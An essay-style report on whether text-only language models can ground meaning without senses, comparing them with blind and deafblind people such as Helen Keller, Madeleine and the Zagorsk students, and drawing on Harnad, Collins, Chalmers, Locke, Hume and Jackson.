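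Keller was six when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived in March 1887. Sullivan gave her a doll and spelled "d-o-l-l" into her hand. Keller enjoyed the game and learned to copy the movements, but she later called this "monkey-like imitation" and wrote that she didn't know she was spelling a word, or even that words existed. She learned "pin", "hat", "cup" and some verbs in the same way, without understanding them, and confused the word for a mug with the words for what was in it. After several weeks, Sullivan spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Keller remembered this as the moment when she realised that everything has a name. Rapaport is cautious about dating the realisation to that moment, because Keller wrote her account many years later, and both her memories and Sullivan's letters suggest that she could already use some spelled words for things.

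Keller's case is a strong example for critics of text-only models. For weeks she was in roughly the position of the octopus, producing correct forms without knowing what they were for. By her account, feeling the thing while the word was spelled into her hand changed this. It is not obvious that more spelling alone would have done so, and a text-only model gets only the equivalent of more spelling.

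Rapaport draws the opposite conclusion. He says that only nerve signals reached Keller's brain, some caused by the water and some by Sullivan's fingers. On this view, a brain is as closed a system as a dictionary. Both sets of signals came through touch, so Keller had to link one set of internal patterns to another. He thinks that meaning consists in relations of this sort among representations inside a mind, and that a computer can have them too.

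This is a good reply to anyone who thinks meaning must reach outside the head. But Keller had two sets of patterns to link, one caused by words and one caused by things, and a text-only model has only the first. Rapaport believes a large enough network of internal relations would be sufficient whatever it came from, but Keller's story doesn't show that, and it fits a computer with sensors much better than a text-only model.

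In *Once More, with Feeling*, Godwin argues that readers underestimate how much information touch and smell carry, particularly for a young brain that has to rely on them. Keller had also once had speech. ETC Journal's *Alone we can do so little; together we can do so much* (2013) contrasts her with Orion, a child born deafblind, who has no memory of language to recover. His education still begins with things he can feel and wants. He has learned to sign "more" for food he likes, and the article recommends building on this with touch, taste and cochlear implants, which give some access to sound.

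Browning and LeCun could also cite an episode from Keller's childhood, when she discovered that the sea was salty by tasting it. Nobody had thought to tell her something so obvious. A language model would have known this, because many people have written that the sea is salty. There may be facts that everyone knows and nobody writes down, but it is hard to give an example in a report, because giving one means writing it down.

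### From one missing sense to none

As with the kidneys, being able to do without any one sense doesn't mean being able to do without all of them. A person may need some minimum number of senses, even if no particular sense is necessary. Satellite navigation has this kind of minimum. A receiver has to calculate its position in three dimensions and the error in its own clock, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. If it can pick up nine, a tall building can block any five of them and the receiver can still calculate its position. If the building blocks six, only three remain, and the receiver can no longer calculate a full position.

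The human senses might be like this. Blind people show that the minimum, if there is one, doesn't include sight. Keller shows that touch, smell, taste and bodily feeling are enough, at least after a year and a half of seeing and hearing. Neither case shows whether the minimum is zero, as it would have to be for a text-only model to meet it. (Chalmers argues that a "pure thinker", which has never had any senses, is at least possible, but he doesn't base this on blind people.) Still, someone can type a position into a receiver that has no signal, and the argument about language models is largely about whether text can do the same for a mind.

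Harnad and his colleagues have tried to measure a minimum in words. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) asks how many words you would need to know already before a dictionary could teach you all the rest. Take a toy dictionary with five entries:

- hot: not cold
- cold: not hot
- ice: very cold water
- water: ice that is no longer cold
- steam: very hot water

If you know only "hot" from experience, you can work out "cold", but "ice" and "water" still define each other. If you also know "water" from experience, you can work out the other three words. So you need at least two words, one from each circle, and there are four possible pairs.

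Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, puts the minimum for real dictionaries at around 1,000 words, again with many possible choices. He warns against treating this as a recipe for raising a child. Lexicographers write dictionaries for adults, and children surely learn far more than the minimum directly. But the idea shows how someone can lose so little by lacking a sense. If a blind person can learn enough words through her hands and ears, other people's descriptions can supply the rest, including the words for colours.

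*Language writ large* is written as a conversation with ChatGPT, in which Harnad argues that a language model can't learn what words refer to from verbal descriptions alone. Someone alone on an island has to learn by trial and error which mushrooms are edible, but a knowledgeable companion could tell them which features to look for, provided they already know what the words for those features refer to. Harnad calls learning by trial and error direct grounding and learning from description indirect grounding, and says that some words have to be grounded directly before others can be grounded indirectly. He concludes that a model has no indirect grounding because it has no direct grounding, though it can still teach a human reader about mushrooms, as a book can.

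Harnad's more recent comments are harsher. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* says that models cheat, because they find patterns in an enormous amount of text written by people whose own words are grounded. *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a 2026 exchange with two chatbots, calls this text their crib notes. He now says that grounding requires the capacity to sense things and act on them in a way nobody could distinguish from a normal human being's. Taken literally, that would rule out Keller, whose dealings with the world were easy to distinguish from those of a sighted and hearing person. He must need a weaker standard, such as some ability to handle things and learn from the results. That would include Keller and exclude text-only models, but a fairly simple robot might meet it.

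### Words that refer through other speakers

Many philosophers would reject the idea that each speaker has to ground their own words. Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart and he used the word as they did. Tyler Burge made a similar argument about a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the man's belief is false, but it is still a belief about arthritis, because he means by the word what other people mean.

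On this view, the blind physicist's "red" refers to red because she uses the word as part of a community that includes sighted people, just as a sighted person who doesn't know what cerise looks like can still ask a shop for cerise paint.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), extend the idea to models. The strings of text in a model's training data have histories. People wrote "elm" because of elms, or because of other people who had dealt with elms. Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, and said that the trail isn't a picture of Churchill, because the ant has no connection with him. A model, by contrast, produces the name "Churchill" because of a long chain of writers that leads back to the man. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that such histories may be enough for the model's words to refer.

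Putnam himself denied, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), that a machine with no sense organs would refer to apples when it talked about them, even if it could hold a conversation. One of his reasons was that it would go on talking in the same way if apples ceased to exist. But the physicist would also go on calling tomatoes red if they all turned blue overnight, until somebody told her.

If the community reply works, it applies to every model that has learned from ordinary human writing, including text-only ones, and to the octopus as well. That is also a reason for unease, because it makes referring to things very easy. A parrot that has learned to say "elm" got the word through a similar chain, and few people think it is talking about trees. Some further condition seems necessary, perhaps using the word in the right range of ways or intending to use it as others do, and critics deny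 that models have such intentions. Referring to something also doesn't imply understanding it well. Putnam's point was that he could refer to elms while knowing very little about them.

### What a model's internal states are about

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that only one, referential grounding, is at issue here. An internal state has referential grounding if it is really about something in the world. Links to sight, touch and movement are a different kind of grounding, and a system could have either kind without the other.

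On their view, a state is about something only if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but nothing put them there for that purpose, so they don't represent it. A fuel gauge does represent the fuel level, because its makers installed it to track the fuel.

Training can give a model's states functions of this sort, particularly the later training that relies on people's ratings. If people prefer the answer that Canberra is the capital of Australia to the answer that Sydney is, training strengthens the states that track the right city because they track it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that this process can produce referential grounding without a camera or body. They also think that text prediction alone might do so, but only in limited domains. Their reply therefore covers text-only models tuned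 with human feedback, but only partly covers other text-only models.

The argument's weak point is that people reward what they believe. If most of them thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the same training would strengthen the wrong answer, which suggests that the state's function is to track people's opinions. The argument is stronger where the reward depends on an actual result, such as whether a piece of code runs. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that since 2023 models have become more multimodal and more often part of systems that use tools, so there are now more such cases.

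### Text as a link to the world

A simpler reply is that text already connects a model to the world. A tomato reflects light into someone's eye, that person writes that it is red, and training on the sentence changes some numbers in a model. The physicist learned everything she knows about the colour of tomatoes in much the same way, from what other people saw and described. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large amounts of text somehow mirror the world, and that language models already understand language in an elementary sense. *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics* traces the whole problem to the assumption that words are linked arbitrarily to their meanings. The statistics of a large body of text are not arbitrary. For instance, the names of nearby towns tend to appear in the same sentences, so a model could recover something like a map from these patterns.

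This reply applies to any text-only model whose training data describe the real world. But a causal link to the world isn't enough, since a tape recorder in a kitchen has one too. The model must also be able to recover the structure of the world from the text, and we need experiments to find out whether it does. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, similarly argues that we should study the representations inside models before deciding what their lack of grounding rules out.

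A learner could get a structure exactly right without knowing what it represents. For example, it could work out a pattern of a hundred points that matched the distances between a hundred towns without knowing that the points were towns. Mandelkern and Linzen can say that the history of words settles what they refer to. Harnad would answer that the history settles this for us but not for the learner. The physicist can connect the pattern for "red" to things she has held, such as a tomato, which a text-only model can't do.

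### When the model gets a camera

The critics disagree about whether adding images would help. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other data, such as photographs, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. Searle disagrees. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) recounts his reply that cameras and microphones would give the man in the Chinese room "just more Chinese", because their input would reach him as further symbols. Rapaport answers that humans, too, receive only more symbols.

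*Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as a matter of degree, and holds that text-only models have none and multimodal models have a shallow kind. If grounding comes in degrees, the objection that models have no senses at all no longer applies to those that take in images. Critics of these models then have to say how much more grounding a model needs, and they have to set a level that Keller met.

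## Whether teaching and conversation can make up for missing senses

Keller depended on other people for her knowledge of colour, and so does anyone blind from birth. Some writers base a third position on this fact. They agree with the critics that a text-only model lacks something a blind person has, but they think the important difference is that the blind person lives among people who talk to her. In their view, her other senses matter mostly because they let her join the conversation. Someone who talks with sighted people all her life can learn from them nearly everything that sight would have taught her, though she may also need some minimal kind of body.

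The sociologist Harry Collins has developed this idea since the 1990s. It grew partly out of an argument about one woman.

### Madeleine

The neurologist Oliver Sacks described his patient Madeleine in his 1985 book *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*. She had been blind from birth, used a wheelchair and couldn't use her hands, even to read braille, so other people read books to her. Yet she spoke fluently and had plenty of common sense.

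Madeleine's case came up in a television series that contrasted the views of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the AI researcher Douglas Lenat by cutting between separate interviews. Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that a computer would need a body to be intelligent. Lenat was trying to write common sense down as millions of explicit facts, such as that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is there too. Dreyfus (1992) recalls that Madeleine was the counterexample to his claim, but doesn't say who raised her case. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, credit Lenat. The argument was that if she could acquire common sense from books without seeing or handling things, a computer might too.

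Dreyfus replied that Madeleine was nothing like a computer. She had physical feelings and emotions, and her body had an inside and an outside and could move through the world with other people's help. She was an expert at dealing with people, so she could empathise with them and share something of how they coped with things. When somebody read to her, she could imagine the scene. Sacks wrote that she had "an imagination filled and sustained, so to speak, by the images of others". Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger, in later exchanges with Collins, stressed that her body gave her a sense of front and back.

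Dreyfus used one of Lenat's own examples to show why this might matter. In "Mary saw a dog in the window, and she wanted it", we take "it" to be the dog. If the sentence ends with "she smashed it" or "she pressed her nose up against it", we take "it" to be the window. Dreyfus thought that we understand such sentences by imagining what we would feel and do, not by looking up facts about dogs and glass. Language models now handle them easily without a body, so the task doesn't require one. Dreyfus may still be right about how Madeleine understood them, in which case her success tells us little about a system that has to handle them some other way.

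Collins and Evans warn that Sacks's account is not a reliable source on this question, because he wrote it for a different purpose, to explain how Madeleine, at about sixty, finally began to use her hands, which had been able to feel all along. Nobody tested which parts of her knowledge came from books, which from conversation and which from her own body. The difference between books and conversation matters here because listening to a book is much closer to what a text-only model does than chatting with a nurse is.

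### A lion that could talk about chairs

Collins agreed with Lenat that Madeleine had learned language without a typical human body, but he also agreed with Dreyfus that computers weren't intelligent. His explanation starts from Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Dreyfus had argued that lions wouldn't share our concept of a chair, because their knees don't bend as ours do. Collins replied in 1996 that Dreyfus had confused the individual with the group. We have the word "chair" because most of us sit on chairs, but a particular speaker doesn't have to sit on them to use the word. A lion cub with the potential to hold a conversation would, if raised among people, talk about chairs as we do, "in spite of its funny legs".

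According to Collins and Evans's separation principle, a community needs both language and practice, since there would be no tennis talk without tennis players, but an individual can come to understand tennis from the talk alone. They call this understanding interactional expertise, and it doesn't include being able to play. The boldest version of their claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that someone who has only talked about a practice can in principle become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone.

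Collins had tried this himself. From the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He couldn't have built a detector, but he learned enough to ask relevant technical questions. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, director of the LIGO detector project. Barish said a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the level the 4-kilometre detectors needed, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the instrument, which the large detectors would need. It hadn't. He then asked whether adding it might introduce noise of its own. Barish said "Of course", but he called this technical noise, not fundamental noise.

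Colour fits the separation principle well, since a blind person can learn colour words from people who see. A text-only model learns from the same people's words, but Collins and Evans use "language" to mean a whole social practice, not only words and grammar. People learn this practice by taking part in it, and much of it is something nobody can state as rules. The lion cub therefore has to grow up with us, and giving it only a library would be a different experiment.

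In Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007), *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, Selinger challenged Collins to show how anything without a body could become fluent in the first place. Collins also conceded that he had shown less about the body's irrelevance than he had thought, but he said that the body Selinger required was still a "vestigial thing". He wanted researchers to study whether and how the ability to join a community declines as a body becomes more minimal.

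By 2020 he had decided that even his agreement with Lenat was too hasty. Families raise dogs and cats in much the same surroundings as their children, but no dog has ever learned to talk. Madeleine could learn because she had a human brain, which evolved in a species with human bodies, and a computer doesn't start with that advantage. He also granted that she had many senses that a computer without robotic parts lacks, but he thought his opponents still had to show that such senses are necessary. Dogs don't support their case, because dogs have excellent senses but lack the right sort of brain. We find out whether engineers can build a substitute for that brain by trying.

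### Passing as someone who sees colour

In *A thousand words is worth a picture*, Collins and Evans (2016) explain how they test interactional expertise with a version of Turing's imitation game played by people. A judge questions two hidden people. One is from the judge's own group and answers naturally, while the other is from a different group and pretends to belong to the judge's.

Their first experiments of this kind, which began in 2004, included colour-blind people who pretended to see colours normally. The judges had normal colour vision and could ask whatever they liked, but they did no better than chance. In the comparison games, colour-blind judges tried to catch people with normal colour vision who were pretending to be colour-blind. Those judges did much better, so the method could expose a pretender. One good question was about traffic lights, because people with normal colour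 vision tend to think that colour-blind people go by the position of the lights, and colour-blind people know this is a mistake.

The researchers ran similar games on absolute pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. People who lacked absolute pitch couldn't convincingly pretend to have it. Colour-blind people also lack a perceptual ability, but they have heard others talk about colour since infancy, whereas most people have rarely heard anyone discuss what it is like to recognise an F sharp. This suggests that not having heard people talk about an ability is more likely to give a pretender away than not having the ability.

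Colour-blindness is still an easy case for Collins, since most colour-blind people can see. In 2007 he and Evans therefore tested people who had been blind from a very early age and who pretended to be sighted. The researchers say that they didn't really believe the strong hypothesis and wanted to find the point at which it failed. They told the sighted judges to ask about things that a child would not have come across before losing their sight, such as how far over the line a tennis ball has to land before the umpire can clearly see that it is out. The results "genuinely surprised" Collins and Evans. The judges found it very hard to identify the blind players, while blind judges were much more successful at identifying sighted people who pretended to be blind.

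Collins and Evans think the difference arises because blind people spend their lives among sighted people and hear them talk, while most sighted people spend little time with blind people. Two critics, Ribeiro and Lima, think the games measure the judges' skill more than the pretenders'. Colour-blind judges know what others wrongly believe about them, so they can ask trick questions, whereas judges with normal colour vision may not know what to ask. Collins and Evans now agree that the judge's skill affects the result. They reply that a pretender still has to give plausible answers, and that colour-blind judges learned what the other group wrongly believes by talking to that group.

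### A stricter test with blind and sighted people

In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) removed the differences between judges' questions by asking eight blind and eight sighted people to imagine crossing a busy street and think aloud, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Seven of the blind volunteers had been blind from birth and one from the age of three, though all had at least some perception of light. Other people then judged the 32 accounts one at a time. The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people who rarely met blind people, and 39 sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around.

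Arsal and colleagues measured performance with a statistic called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of genuine accounts accepted) − z(share of fake accounts accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A judge who guesses has a d′ of 0. The percentages in the table show the share of right answers a judge with each d′ would get if they favoured neither "genuine" nor "fake".

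| Judges | Spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind | Spotting blind people who pretended to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 (68%) | 0.24 (55%) |
| Sighted specialists | 0.68 (63%) | 0.40 (58%) |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 (59%) | 0.67 (63%) |

The blind judges were the best at detecting people who pretended to be blind, as Collins would expect. But sighted judges also detected blind people pretending to be sighted more often than chance, although Arsal and colleagues had predicted that they wouldn't. The blind volunteers were good at pretending, but not perfect. One gave a plausible account of making eye contact with a driver who was turning right. The judges might also have noticed something unrelated to sight, since the blind volunteers were about twenty years older on average and most of the sighted ones were undergraduates.

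A small experiment can easily find that judges do "no better than chance" even when they can tell the difference. If sighted judges could detect a blind pretender 63 per cent of the time, an experiment with twenty games would give a statistically significant result, by the usual 5 per cent standard, only about one time in five. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that language can replace sight completely, though it is better evidence that language can replace much of it.

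### What passing the game shows

A blind person who passes can answer questions she didn't prepare for in ways that sighted people accept, which takes more than memorised facts. To say how far over the line a tennis ball must be for someone to see that it's out, she has to combine what she knows about the ball, the court and human eyesight. Passing doesn't show that she knows what seeing the ball is like. Collins deliberately avoids that question by defining understanding in terms of what the game can test.

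The game also doesn't show that her answers came from language alone, since she may well have held a tennis ball and heard one bounce. Collins and Evans admit that the strong hypothesis is hard to prove because it requires a successful player whose understanding comes purely from language, which is rare. A text-only model meets that condition. If one answered the tennis question well, its answers would be cleaner evidence about how much language contains than any blind person's could be.

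Passing the test would be weaker evidence about the model's intelligence, since the model may have learned from sighted people's answers about line calls. But Collins's own standard makes it hard for him to dismiss a model that passes. If a demanding imitation game tests understanding, he can ask for harder questions, but he can't consistently say that no answers from the model could ever count as evidence.

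### The deafblind students of Zagorsk

In 1963 the Soviet Union opened a boarding school in Zagorsk, a town near Moscow, for deafblind children, who have much less access to conversation than blind children who can hear. Four of its pupils later graduated in psychology from Moscow State University. The psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov ran the teaching programme, and the philosopher Evald Ilyenkov used the programme to support a theory of how minds form.

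Meshcheryakov (1974), in *Awakening to Life*, describes the teaching of deafblind children as a kind of experiment in how far their abilities could develop. The method began with practical tasks. To teach a child to eat with a spoon, an adult put the child's hand around it and guided it to the mouth. As the child began to help, the adult did less, until the child could manage alone. Gestures grew out of these shared actions, and words came later. Ilyenkov thought that a child acquires a mind in this way. In his view, spoons and chairs are made for human purposes, and a child who learns to use them with other people takes on those purposes and learns to think.

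The philosopher David Dubrovsky disputed what the four students proved. *What's Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence?*, by Efimov, Dubrovsky and Matveev, says the official story presented all four as deaf and blind from birth, with no language or conscious thought before their education. In fact, they had all lost their sight and hearing later, when they could already speak. Two still had some hearing, and the other two could see well enough to travel around the city on public transport. The best known of them, Alexander Suvorov, went blind at three and deaf at nine. Dubrovsky (2023) says that critics exposed the falsification during perestroika, in the late 1980s, and that Ilyenkov's followers still suppress it.

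In contrast, *Zagorsk Experiment and the Fate of the Scientist*, a tribute to Suvorov, who died in 2024, maintains that the four graduates "practically validated" the theories of Ilyenkov, Meshcheryakov and their predecessors. In his own book, Meshcheryakov is more open than the official story. He writes that deafblindness usually results from an illness, and he recorded "some residual sight" in a boy who was preparing for school in 1969. Even so, if the four students could already speak, their success can't show that teachers built their minds from nothing, though it does show how much good teaching can achieve.

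Marie Heurtin, a French girl deafblind from birth, is a better case for Ilyenkov because Dubrovsky's objection about earlier sight and hearing doesn't apply to her. According to Meshcheryakov, people said that at nine she behaved "like a wild animal", and a mental hospital put her in an isolation ward. Specialists later found that her brain was normal and that she could learn. But she still had touch, and Dubrovsky also argues that children are born with a disposition to learn language, so teachers never start from nothing.

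Suvorov himself argued that everyone needs imagination to form a picture of reality, so a deafblind person's picture isn't different in kind just because it relies on imagination (Bakhurst and Padden, 1991, *The Meshcheryakov Experiment*). This is close to what Sacks said about Madeleine. Suvorov's argument makes the gap between deafblind people and others look smaller, but he was writing about people whose imagination could draw on a good deal of contact with things.

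According to Ilyenkov's theory, words only work because the child has already done things with other people. If he is right, a text-only model has skipped the most important step. This is nearly the opposite of the conclusion sometimes drawn from the Zagorsk programme, that intelligence can be built from language. Efimov and colleagues also say that deafblind children always pass through gesture on their way to speech or braille, and they use this against Agüera y Arcas's suggestion that language can fill the gap left by missing senses. This is a good reason not to treat the Zagorsk students as human versions of a text-only model, but it doesn't show that a machine must learn in the same order as a child.

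### Whether a language model takes part in the conversation

Everyone in these cases had other people who answered them. Madeleine's carers talked with her, colour-blind people argue with their families about whether a jumper is green, and the Zagorsk pupils had teachers who held their hands. During its main stage of training, a text-only model is more like someone who overhears an enormous number of conversations but can't join in. It does answer people later, and the ratings that developers use in later training are a form of correction, though a limited one compared with what a child receives while growing up.

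In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) doesn't think learning from the internet is equivalent to growing up in a society, where a child learns early that other people mind about lies. He thinks this difference explains some of what goes wrong with language models. He calls their improvement in handling language startling and accepts that learning from the internet could let them keep up with changes in human knowledge. But he says they have no moral compass, because they state fabrications as fluently as facts.

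*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how models gather data with how scientists build knowledge. One of its examples is a study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a paper from the fringe of their field. A reader who knew only the published literature might not see what was wrong with such a paper. Collins theorises that specialists develop this judgement by talking to one another, and that much of it never appears in print.

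This objection is more specific than the complaint that models have no senses, and it would also apply to a model with cameras. If it is right, models should be weak on questions whose answers people share in conversation but don't write down. Questions about colour probably aren't among them, since people have written so much about it. A blind person in a remote village with few books might therefore rely on conversation to learn about colour far more than a model does.

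The objection is also partly about how developers happen to build these systems. A conversation usually leaves a current model's internal numbers unchanged, so a correction may be lost when the conversation ends unless the system saves it in a note or developers use it in later training. A blind child who is told that flamingos are pink doesn't normally need to be told again every day. A model that kept what it learned from the people it talked to would be much closer to Collins's lion cub, even if it still had no eyes.

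## Whether thought needs senses, and what is lost without colour experience

Madeleine, Keller and the Zagorsk students could all sense something, so their lives don't show whether a mind could do without any senses, and probably no human life ever will. Philosophers have instead asked whether a thinker with no senses is possible in principle, and what it would be unable to understand.

### A mind that has never sensed anything

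Chalmers argues against what he calls the sense-thought thesis, that thinking requires the capacity to sense, either at the time of the thought or earlier. The thesis therefore allows for a person who loses every sense in an accident and goes on thinking. It covers all possible thinkers, not only humans, so it is stronger than the view of Aristotle and Aquinas, who held that humans need senses to think but made an exception for God and angels.

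Chalmers distinguishes three parts of sensing: input, experience and picture-like representation. Any one of them counts as sensing here, and so does feeling the position of your own legs. This broad definition makes it harder for him to find a counterexample to the claim that thought needs senses, because the counterexample has to lack all of these. He offers a "pure thinker", which can think but has never been able to sense and can't even form mental images.

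In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined something close to a pure thinker, a man who comes into existence all at once, fully grown and floating in the air. His eyes are covered, he feels no breeze, and his arms and legs don't touch each other. Avicenna thought this man would be sure that he existed but would not affirm that he had limbs. On a common reading, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body. The story also suggests that someone can think while sensing nothing. But the floating man still has the capacity to see and touch, and he may notice sensations inside his body, so a defender of the sense-thought thesis can accept the story.

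Chalmers asks us to imagine an AI system with no inputs, outputs or imagery, which thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. The usual proof starts with any finite list of primes. Multiplying them together and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. For 2, 3 and 5, that number is 31. Its prime factors therefore can't be on the list, so no finite list of primes is complete. No step in this proof seems to require senses or a body.

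Chalmers then argues from what we can conceive to what is possible. He thinks that if something seems conceivable, it is possible unless there is a defeater, meaning a reason to think that we haven't really conceived it or that conceivability is misleading in this case. For example, people could once imagine finding water that wasn't H₂O, but after chemists discovered what water is made of, most philosophers concluded that such a liquid would only resemble water. Similarly, scientists might discover that all human thinking depends on some process that requires senses. We might then say that a system without senses was only "schminking", Chalmers's word for something superficially similar to thinking.

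He doubts that our concept of thinking is so closely tied to human beings. He also says that a system that schminked would be on a par with one that thought. The second answer matters more for general intelligence, because a machine that proved a result about primes by schminking would still have proved it.

### Theories that might rule pure thinkers out

Chalmers considers several theories that might rule out a pure thinker. He accepts that some thoughts depend on the senses, the surroundings or the body, but a theory would have to show that all thoughts do.

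Concept empiricism is the view that concepts consist partly of sensory experiences or representations. Many people accept this for the concept "red". The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz extend it to every human concept, including mathematical ones. Chalmers answers that the research favours a mixture of mental representations, some tied to a particular sense and some not, and that the evidence for the second sort is strongest in areas like mathematics. Even if Barsalou were right about people, other things might still have concepts without a sensory basis, and Barsalou himself allows that AI systems might.

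Externalism is the view that what a thought is about can depend on the thinker's surroundings, as in Putnam's example of the elm. Chalmers finds this very plausible for a concept like water. But a thinker who doesn't rely on other people for the meaning of "two" could apparently think that two plus two is four in any surroundings or none.

Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark argued that the mind can extend into the world. In their view, a notebook can be part of a person's memory if it does for that person what memory in the head does for others. They compare the notebook with ordinary memory, so they assume that some thinking happens without such tools. Other philosophers hold that thinking depends on the body or on movement. Chalmers accepts this for some thinking. He allows that arithmetic may require mental action, but sees little reason to believe that it requires the ability to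 move.

He describes these arguments as quick and far from conclusive. A critic could deny from the start that we have really imagined a pure thinker. Perhaps we have only imagined a machine whose internal states we can interpret as arithmetic, as we do with a pocket calculator, and then added the word "thinks". It is also unclear where the machine's concept of "two" came from. Children learn to count by counting things, but a being with no input would need to have the concept built in or develop it by itself. Even if such a being is possible, that wouldn't show that training on text can produce a thinker.

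Chalmers aims to rebut only one argument, that language models can't think because they lack senses. He leaves aside other arguments, such as that thought requires biology or that models have no intention to communicate. He also points out that language models aren't pure thinkers as he fully defines the term, because they take in text.

### What a being without senses could not fully understand

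A pure thinker could think "I think, therefore I am". It could have concepts of cause, law, truth and existence, and could suppose something outside it was causing its thoughts. If it could observe its own thinking, it might develop a small science of why one thought follows another. But Chalmers accepts that it could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", or concepts of bodily action such as dancing. It could know the mathematics of space without the idea of space we get from perception. It could not look at an object and think "that one", and it could probably think about Barack Obama only as whoever fits a certain description.

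Language removes many of these limits. Chalmers describes a "pure thinker/talker", which can understand and produce words but has no other contact with the world. If people tell it that Obama was president of the United States and is from Hawaii, it can come to think about Obama himself, much as we think about people we know only from newspapers. It can learn about water in the same way. The word "red" is harder, because the thinker/talker could use it knowledgeably and still only partly understand it.

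A partial understanding of redness can have two parts. One is deference, or relying on sighted people for what the word refers to, as Putnam relied on others for "elm". The other is structure, the pattern of relations between red and the other colours. Suppose, as a simplification, that red, yellow, green and blue are evenly spaced in that order around a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring colours are about 1.41 apart, and opposite colours are 2 apart. Swapping red and green leaves all the distances the same, so someone who knew only the distances between four unlabelled points couldn't tell which was red and which was green.

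Real colours are less symmetrical. The strongest yellow, for example, is much lighter than the strongest blue. A fuller description might therefore leave only one point in the pattern where red could go. But working out where red belongs in a pattern seems different from knowing what it looks like, and philosophers have discussed that difference for centuries.

The blind physicist has this partial understanding only of visual words, but a thinker/talker would understand "painful", "loud" and "dancing" no better than that too.

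### Scarlet, pineapple and a missing shade of blue

The English philosopher John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding* (1689), argued that no words could give a blind person the idea of a colour. He held that a definition conveys an idea by naming its parts, and that the idea of scarlet has no parts to name. He tells of a studious blind man who had thought hard about visible things, with help from his books and friends, and boasted one day that he understood what scarlet was. When a friend asked him to explain, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet.

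According to Locke's theory, a blind man can understand the word "statue", because he can feel shapes, but not "picture". Someone who has seen all the colours but never a rainbow can understand the word "rainbow" from a description of its shape and the order of its colours, but a person blind from birth can't. Explaining what causes the sensation doesn't help either. Some of Locke's contemporaries thought light was a stream of little globules striking the back of the eye. Locke says that telling a blind man this would give him no more idea of light than telling him that fairies were hitting tennis balls against people's foreheads. On this view, the physicist's knowledge of wavelengths is only knowledge of what causes colour sensations.

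But Locke allows that comparisons can help. If you have never eaten a pineapple, someone can tell you which familiar tastes it resembles, which gives you a better idea of its taste but not the taste itself. The blind man's trumpet may be a comparison of this sort, since a trumpet and a scarlet coat both stand out from their surroundings. The Turkish painter Esref Armagan, who was born blind, likens red to the feel of something hot, according to Medical Xpress (2018). Locke would presumably object to this for the same reason. These comparisons convey something only to people who have heard a trumpet or felt heat, and a text-only model that repeats them has done neither.

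In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the first section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume turned Locke's point into a general rule that every simple idea first comes from a sensation or feeling that it copies. As evidence, he argued that people born blind or deaf have none of the ideas that belong to the missing sense. He also gave a counterexample to his own rule, in which a man has seen every colour over thirty years except one shade of blue. When the man sees all the other shades of blue arranged from deepest to lightest, he notices a gap, and Hume thinks he could imagine the missing shade.

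Hume thought the exception too unusual to affect his rule. *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra* argues that it may instead show that his empiricism rests on a mistake. The example does show that a pattern can sometimes lead to an idea that experience never supplied. But it doesn't help a person blind from birth very much, because Hume's man starts from the shades on either side of the gap and she has none.

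### Mary leaves her room

Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, comes from a 1982 paper by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Using black-and-white books and a black-and-white television, she has learned everything that the physical sciences could ever tell her about colour and the brain. Then she goes outside and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson argued as follows:

1. Before leaving the room, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing red.
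2. When she sees the tomato, she learns a further fact, namely what it is like to see red.
3. So not every fact about seeing red is physical.

Jackson's target was physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and he later gave up the argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* identifies nine controversial assumptions in the argument, including that Mary learns anything. Daniel Dennett denied that she does. He imagined people trying to trick Mary by giving her a bright blue banana. She notices the trick at once because she already knows exactly how blue and yellow things affect her nervous system.

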